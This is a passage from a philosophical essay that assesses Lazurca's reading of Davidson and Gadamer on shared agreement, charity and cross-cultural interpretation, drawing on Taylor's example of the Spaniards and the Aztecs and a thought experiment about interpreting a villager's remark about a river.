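Davidson also requires people to share many beliefs, and this agreement cannot be so brief, since people do not adopt most of someone's beliefs for a few minutes and then drop them. He wrote in 1977 that successful communication proves the existence of a "largely correct, shared, view of how things are". Some readers infer that all human beings must hold the same general picture of the world before they meet. Lazurca rejects this reading. Davidson refused to say that everybody has the same conceptual scheme, and in his later work on triangulation he argued that the content of our beliefs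 depends on interaction with other people, so there are no beliefs to share before any such interaction.

The point about triangulation proves less than Lazurca wants. Kurt and his interpreter learned about rain from different families, so they already agree that rain is wet when they meet, although neither knows that the other believes it.

In *Truth and Method*, Gadamer usually treats agreement as the goal of a conversation, a view Davidson could accept. In later essays, Gadamer puts more weight on an agreement that precedes the conversation. He argues against Schleiermacher that misunderstanding can arise only where people already understand each other fairly well, and he calls what they have in common a "sustaining agreement".

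Suppose a woman tells a plumber that the bathroom tap is dripping, and he goes to the wrong bathroom. They can clear this up in a few words because they both know what a tap is, why a drip matters, and that a house can have two bathrooms. In a postscript to *Truth and Method*, Gadamer says that speakers have to agree about more than words and grammar, and that they also leave much of the subject undisputed. The woman and the plumber both take for granted that a house should have taps.

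This is close to Davidson's argument that people can disagree only against a background of agreement. Lazurca sees a difficulty in Gadamer's version, however. If what people mean takes shape in dialogue, as Gadamer holds, there seems to be no definite answer to what the woman and the plumber agreed on before they spoke. Gadamer's answer is that they were already in a conversation, since each had talked about houses and repairs with people who had talked to other people, and so on back through the history of their language. That is plausible for two people from the same town, but it does not help with strangers whose ancestors never had any contact.

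### Two German words

Lazurca addresses the case of strangers by distinguishing two German words that English translators often render as "agreement". He thinks earlier commentators have conflated them.

*Einverständnis*, translated literally as "one understanding", is the agreement among speakers of one language. It covers how they use words and what they take for granted about the things they discuss. Someone learning German cannot rely on it, because she is still trying to acquire it. So if all understanding rests on some earlier agreement, as Gadamer says, there must be another kind of agreement.

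Aristotle said that words have their meanings by *syntheke*, usually translated "by convention". Gadamer translates it as *Übereinkunft*, which ordinarily means an arrangement or convention. He thinks "by convention" misleads people into imagining that human beings once got together and decided what to call things, which they could not have done without already having a language. Sailors can agree that a certain flag means "I have a pilot on board", but they do so in words they already have. Gadamer concludes that invented languages always depend on natural ones, and that nobody ever made the agreement underlying natural languages. In a community with a language, he says, we "are always already in agreement".

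On Lazurca's reading, this deeper agreement consists in taking part in shared practices, an idea Gadamer worked out most clearly in a 1992 essay on ritual and language. For example, a baby and her father pass a spoon back and forth and wave at the door long before she understands "thank you" or "goodbye". When she learns the words, they become part of something the two already do.

Davidson similarly says that one person can teach another only if each sees the other reacting to their surroundings much as he does himself. Lazurca is right that Gadamer asks for more. A father and daughter who both turn towards a barking dog would meet Davidson's condition, but they are not yet doing anything together. Waving goodbye is something people do *with* one another, and a child can get it wrong.

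It is less clear that this extra requirement explains how strangers manage to talk. "Sharing a practice" can mean taking part in it together, as the father and daughter do, or only having practices of the same kind. When a Norwegian fisherman meets a camel herder, each comes from a people who greet one another, eat together and give presents, but the two men have never greeted each other. If Gadamer requires people to have taken part in practices together, the men do not meet the requirement, yet they can learn to talk. If similar practices are enough, the men do not yet have an agreement, only a similarity that will help them reach one, and Davidson could accept that.

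### Malpas and the interplay between speakers

Jeff Malpas does not think Gadamer and Davidson are opposed on this point, because "Gadamer, Davidson, and the Ground of Understanding" traces both accounts to the interplay between speakers and their world. In *What is Common to All*, Malpas (2011, quoted in Lazurca) says that understanding cannot depend on any "preexisting, determinate, 'internalized' agreement".

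On Malpas's view, people in conversation coordinate much as two removal men who have never met do when they carry a piano down a staircase. The men respond to the piano, the stairs and each other, so if a piano leg catches on the banister, they both stop. They don't need to begin with a plan, and nobody could write a complete list of the beliefs that allow them to do it.

Lazurca accepts that parts of *Truth and Method* fit this reading, but he thinks the later essays exclude it because Gadamer says there so often that agreement comes first. He is probably right about the essays. But Malpas denies only that understanding rests on a *determinate* agreement, and Lazurca himself says that we cannot assign any determinate content to Gadamer's sustaining agreement, so the two readings are closer than they look. Gadamer can hold that something has to be in place beforehand without holding that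 it is a fixed set of opinions. The removal men both had to know what it is to carry something with another person, and without that knowledge their responsiveness to the piano would not have been enough.

### Making other people like ourselves

Critics suspect that, on theories like these, we understand other people only so far as we find our own opinions in them. Davidson's interpreter relies partly on her own view of what is true to decide what a speaker means, and Gadamer's reader hopes to reach agreement.

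Critics have made this complaint more often about Gadamer. According to Lorraine Code's collection *Feminist Interpretations of Hans Georg Gadamer*, the French philosopher Jacques Derrida saw Gadamer's good will towards other people's views as a disguised will to dominate, which assimilates whatever is different. Taylor Carman, reviewing the *Cambridge Companion* edited by Dostal, says more mildly that Gadamer's readings of other philosophers sometimes seem to rest on "an arbitrary preference for harmony". Lazurca reports that Gadamer called the charge "the weightiest objection" to his philosophy.

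Carman argues that openness will not resolve the dispute over abortion, because either abortion violates the rights of a fetus or it does not. That seems right, but two opponents might talk until they both see that they object equally to killing people and disagree about when there is a person to kill. They would then agree about what divides them, and each could state the other's view in a form the other accepts. Lazurca takes Gadamer to require this sort of agreement, a common grasp of the matter at issue, which people can reach without changing sides. Gadamer did not always make this clear, and his advice to expect a text to be true can easily suggest a stronger requirement.

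Gadamer's later writings on solidarity also count against the charge. Midtgarden, following the philosopher Georgia Warnke, contrasts them with Rorty's. For Rorty, solidarity depends on identifying with other people, so that they come to count as "us". Gadamer's account does not require a common identity and emphasises recognising that others are different.

This shows that Gadamer did not want to assimilate others. But a person can listen with the best intentions and still hear only what is familiar. Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher, thinks Davidson's theory is especially open to this danger.

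### What the Spaniards made of the Aztecs

Taylor accepts Davidson's argument that no people could be completely unintelligible to us, but he thinks it is "too powerful". In his view, it rules out total incomprehension, which we never meet, and leaves us with the partial misunderstandings that we do meet. He argues this in "Understanding the Other" and in "Gadamer on the Human Sciences", a chapter of *The Cambridge Companion to Gadamer* (2002).

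His example is the Spanish conquest of Mexico. When the conquistadors learned that Aztec priests cut out the hearts of living people, they readily concluded that, since they themselves worshipped God, the Aztecs must worship the Devil.

That explanation was quite charitable in one respect. The Spaniards believed in the Devil, so on their reading the Aztecs were right that a powerful being wanted the hearts, and wrong only to serve him. An interpreter who only tried to make the Aztecs agree with her as much as possible might have accepted it.

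The Spaniards classified the Aztecs using the words they already had, "God" and "Devil". Taylor says that this entirely violates what Davidson intended. He blames an ambiguity in the instruction to make a speaker's words come out true in "my language", which may mean the language I speak when I first meet the stranger or the richer one I speak after I have tried to understand him. Someone who keeps to the first language will almost certainly distort what the stranger says, as the Spaniards did.

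The Aztecs had a different account. Later in the sixteenth century, Nahuatl speakers told the Franciscan friar Bernardino de Sahagún that the gods had given their own lives so that the sun would move. One of their words for offerings, *nextlahualli*, means the payment of a debt. A Spaniard had no ready word for a debt to dead gods that the living paid in blood, so he would have had to describe it. He would also have had to attribute to the Aztecs a belief that he thought was false, even given his own belief in the Devil.

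Taylor thinks the Spaniards were right on one point, that the killings corresponded to something in their own churches. He contrasts them with an American social scientist who explained the killings by the Aztecs' need for protein, which would make a slaughterhouse the right comparison. Taylor says that someone who starts with the slaughterhouse "gets nowhere". This is a little too strong, since a shortage of protein might have helped the custom spread whatever the priests believed, but it would not tell us what they believed. The comparison with the Mass is much more useful, because Christians also speak of a god who died for human beings and of a debt that his death paid. Once we see the likeness, we can also see where the two differ, since Christians believe that one death paid the debt for good.

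### Do we need the word "scheme"?

Taylor concludes that the Mass and the Aztec rite are rival ways of construing the same thing, and that we need something like the idea of a conceptual scheme to say so. He prefers Gadamer's word "horizon" because horizons move and widen. Davidson would ask what this same thing is. Taylor sees that if we call it "religion", we bring in whatever that word means to us and drift back towards the Spaniards' reading. He therefore calls it a dimension of the human condition for which we have no stable, culturally neutral name. He bases this on the assumption that we and the Aztecs share the same humanity, which he admits somebody could in principle challenge.

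His warning about labels may apply to his own example. *Deconstructing the Aztec human sacrifice* argues that "human sacrifice" is a misnomer that the Spaniards spread to justify their invasion, and that many early descriptions rest on hearsay. Archaeologists have since uncovered hundreds of skulls from a great rack beside the main temple in Mexico City, so there is no serious doubt that the Aztecs displayed the heads of many dead people. But the word "sacrifice", which makes the comparison with the Mass so natural, may still owe something to the Spaniards.

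Taylor is on firmer ground when he says that the idea of a horizon helps an interpreter who has gone wrong find out which of her own assumptions caused the mistake. His example is the word "opinion". Many of us suppose that everyone has, or ought to have, a personal opinion about religion, so we describe other peoples as holding religious opinions. We may then find a people for whom belief is not a matter of personal choice, and who could see a private opinion only as rebellion or heresy. When we notice this, we understand them better, and we also see for the first time that having opinions is a peculiarity of ours. Taylor's slogan is "no understanding the other without a changed understanding of self", because he thinks that neither discovery is possible without the other.

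This can be uncomfortable, and he speaks of an "identity cost". Conquerors have usually avoided it, because nobody could force them to doubt that they already had all the words they needed, while the people they ruled have often borne it painfully. The slogan fits cases where we had taken our own way of doing something to be the only way. It does not fit every case, since you can learn that the family next door eats at five o'clock without seeing yourself differently.

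Davidson can accept most of this. His interpreter can expand her own language, and he allowed that languages can differ locally in their concepts. His argument against conceptual schemes does not rule out horizons that overlap and change. But he said very little about how an interpreter discovers that her language is too poor, and Taylor is right that this is often the hardest part. It seems much more important than whether we speak of schemes, horizons or habits of mind.

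Taylor also denies that his view is a form of relativism. He expects a history of the Roman Empire written in China in the twenty-fifth century to differ from ours, because its authors will have other assumptions to overcome and will find other things about the Romans puzzling. He says only that the two groups of historians will ask different questions, whereas a relativist would say that the same statement about Rome could be true in one history and false in the other. For Taylor, we can still rank histories by their accuracy and by how much they distort. He adds that one history is more comprehensive than another if it makes more points of view intelligible to one another. That is a merit, but a more comprehensive history can still be inaccurate, since a historian could take account of many points of view and get the date of a battle wrong.

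Ruth Abbey raises a different objection in *Comparativists and cosmopolitans on cross cultural conversations*. She finds that an earlier essay by Taylor discusses conversation at length but treats the people being interpreted as passive rather than as agents. During the conquest of Mexico, for example, the Mexicans were interpreting the Spaniards from the start. Cortés could speak to the Aztec rulers only because Malintzin, an enslaved woman who knew both Nahuatl and Maya, translated for him, at first together with a Spaniard who had lived among the Maya after a shipwreck. The Spaniards depended on her interpretation for most of what they could interpret themselves.

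### What people from different traditions have in common

Gadamer worked out his account of understanding mainly for old texts, and Taylor applies it to foreign cultures. Hayashi points out in *Hermeneutics and the Possibility of Cross-Cultural Understanding* that the two cases differ. For Gadamer, a reader has some familiarity with what an old text is about because she and the text belong to the same tradition. Europeans and Aztecs had no common tradition, so something else has to provide the familiarity.

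Hayashi thinks Taylor's answer lies in "human constants" such as birth, death, marriage, drought and plenty. *Fusing Horizons*, a chapter of a later book by Taylor and the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, develops this idea by distinguishing two levels of communication. The first relies on people everywhere having similar bodies and needing food and shelter, so explorers and islanders can start to learn each other's languages on the day they meet. Both know that a moving rabbit will catch the other's eye, and that there is no use pointing at one behind a tree. The second level concerns honour, ritual, and what people think makes a life good. A visitor may see a man fly into a rage at a seemingly harmless remark and have no idea what was insulting about it, and may even be wrong to call it a matter of honour.

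According to Dreyfus and Taylor, everyone accepts that we can communicate about food and rabbits, and the hard question is how we come to understand each other about ritual and honour. Human constants, such as every people's need to do something about its dead, help with this, but a visitor cannot learn from them what a particular funeral means.

In a 1985 essay that Hayashi explains, Taylor proposes a "language of perspicuous contrast", which sets our way of life and another people's side by side as two possible ways of dealing with the same constants. He applies it to magic, such as a rite performed over fields. Some observers call the rite primitive technology, a mistaken attempt to make crops grow. Others call it symbolic, a way of expressing what the harvest means to the people. Taylor suggests that both descriptions may go wrong in the same way, because we separate controlling nature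 from expressing our place in it, and the people performing the rite may not. If we present this separation as one possibility among others, we don't have to fit the rite into either of our categories, and we can still say that it fails to make the crops grow. The philosopher Peter Winch wanted to describe each society in its own terms, and Taylor objects that we could then never find a society mistaken.

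### Donald and Hans

Lazurca tests Gadamer and Davidson on a case in which the correct interpretation attributes to the speaker a belief that the interpreter thinks is false. He imagines two interpreters, Donald, who follows Davidson, and Hans, who follows Gadamer. They hear a sentence that has only two possible readings, one of which is correct.

Lazurca does not say what the sentence is. Suppose a woman in a riverside village says it whenever the water rises. It may mean "The river is in flood", which is true, or "The river is angry", said by someone who believes the river is alive and has a temper. Suppose the second reading is correct.

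Donald can ask the woman to explain herself or rephrase. If this does not help, he has only his own beliefs to go on. Hans assumes that people in a village use words the same way, so he can also listen to her neighbours. If one of them applies the same word to a man who has just slammed a door, the reading about floods starts to look doubtful. Lazurca grants that such evidence can rule out a reading but never prove one. He also grants that Davidson could call it unnecessary, since Donald might in principle learn as much by talking to the woman long enough.

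Lazurca then makes the case harder by supposing that nothing the neighbours say favours either reading. Donald, he argues, will choose "The river is in flood", because it makes the woman right, and will end up in a "pseudo-agreement" with her. Hans does better, because the mere possibility of the other reading makes him notice his own assumption that rivers have no feelings and treat it as an open question. He then chooses "The river is angry", because the villagers are more likely to agree with one another than to agree both with one another and with an outsider. Lazurca concludes, "The more conformity we presuppose, the more deviation we can detect."

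Under Davidson's theory, Donald can consult the neighbours, so he is not as badly off as this suggests. Davidson's interpreter watched many German speakers before she decided what "Es regnet" meant. Davidson held that the woman need not speak as her neighbours do, so their usage cannot settle what she means. But she talks to them every day and expects them to understand her, which makes their usage good evidence. Donald can therefore hear everything Hans hears, and he differs only in not assuming beforehand that she speaks as they do.

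Nor does charity force Donald to choose the reading about floods. Lazurca says in a note that Davidson's change from maximising agreement to optimising it makes no difference here, but it seems to make all the difference. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, explain that Davidson's two principles, coherence and correspondence, can conflict. Sometimes an interpreter can keep a speaker rational only by giving her false beliefs, or beliefs very unlike the interpreter's own. Suppose the woman leaves a bowl of rice on the bank after she has spoken, and apologises to the water for having washed a dirty blanket in it:

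| | "The river is in flood" | "The river is angry" |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Donald thinks the sentence true | yes | no |
| Why she leaves the rice | no obvious reason | to calm the river |
| Why she apologises | no obvious reason | she thinks she offended it |

By the principle of charity, Donald should prefer the reading about anger. It attributes one large mistake to the woman but makes sense of everything else she does, whereas the reading about floods makes one sentence true and leaves her behaviour unexplained.

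Lazurca might reply that his case excludes evidence like the rice, because he has stipulated that nothing settles the matter. But then nothing the woman or her neighbours ever say or do depends on whether they think the river is angry. In that case, it is hard to see what makes the reading about anger the correct one, and Davidson would deny that anything does. If Lazurca means only that Donald has not found the evidence yet, Donald can wait, because the principle of charity does not require him to decide right away.

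Hans's final step also fails. Suppose that he visits a hundred villages. In every one, the villagers agree among themselves about whether rivers have feelings, and in ninety they agree with Hans that rivers have none. Lazurca is right that agreement among the villagers is more common than agreement that also includes Hans. It could not be less common, since every case of the wider agreement is also a case of the narrower one. But the reading on which people believe in angry rivers would still be wrong in ninety of the villages. Hans needs to compare those ninety with the other ten, and agreement among neighbours does not help him do that, because it occurs in all hundred.

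If Hans followed this rule, he would choose the stranger reading whenever he was in doubt. English speakers talk about an angry sea, and a visitor who followed the rule might report that the English think the sea has feelings. Gadamer does not recommend the rule, since putting a prejudice at risk does not mean adopting the other person's view. On Gadamer's account, Hans has found a question to ask, and he should keep talking to the villagers, as Donald should.

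Lazurca's conclusion is still partly right. If the villagers used their words at random, neither interpreter could notice anything unusual about what one villager said. But this shows that conformity among the villagers helps interpreters. It does not follow that Hans must share more with the villagers to understand greater differences between himself and them.

Assuming that people conform can also hide differences between them. On Lazurca's account, Gadamer requires the members of a community to use language in largely the same way, which Davidson denied when he said that speakers need not be "rough linguistic facsimiles of their friends and parents". Suppose one old man in the village stopped believing in the river's temper years ago and now uses the sentence only to mean that the water is high. Hans expects him to mean what everybody else means, so he is likely to miss this. Donald interprets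 him as an individual, so he is more likely to notice the difference, for example from the fact that the man never brings any rice.

Hans does have one advantage. He expects one of his own assumptions to get in the way, and he looks for it. Donald could do the same, and would if he were sensible, but he would not have learned to do so from the principle of charity.
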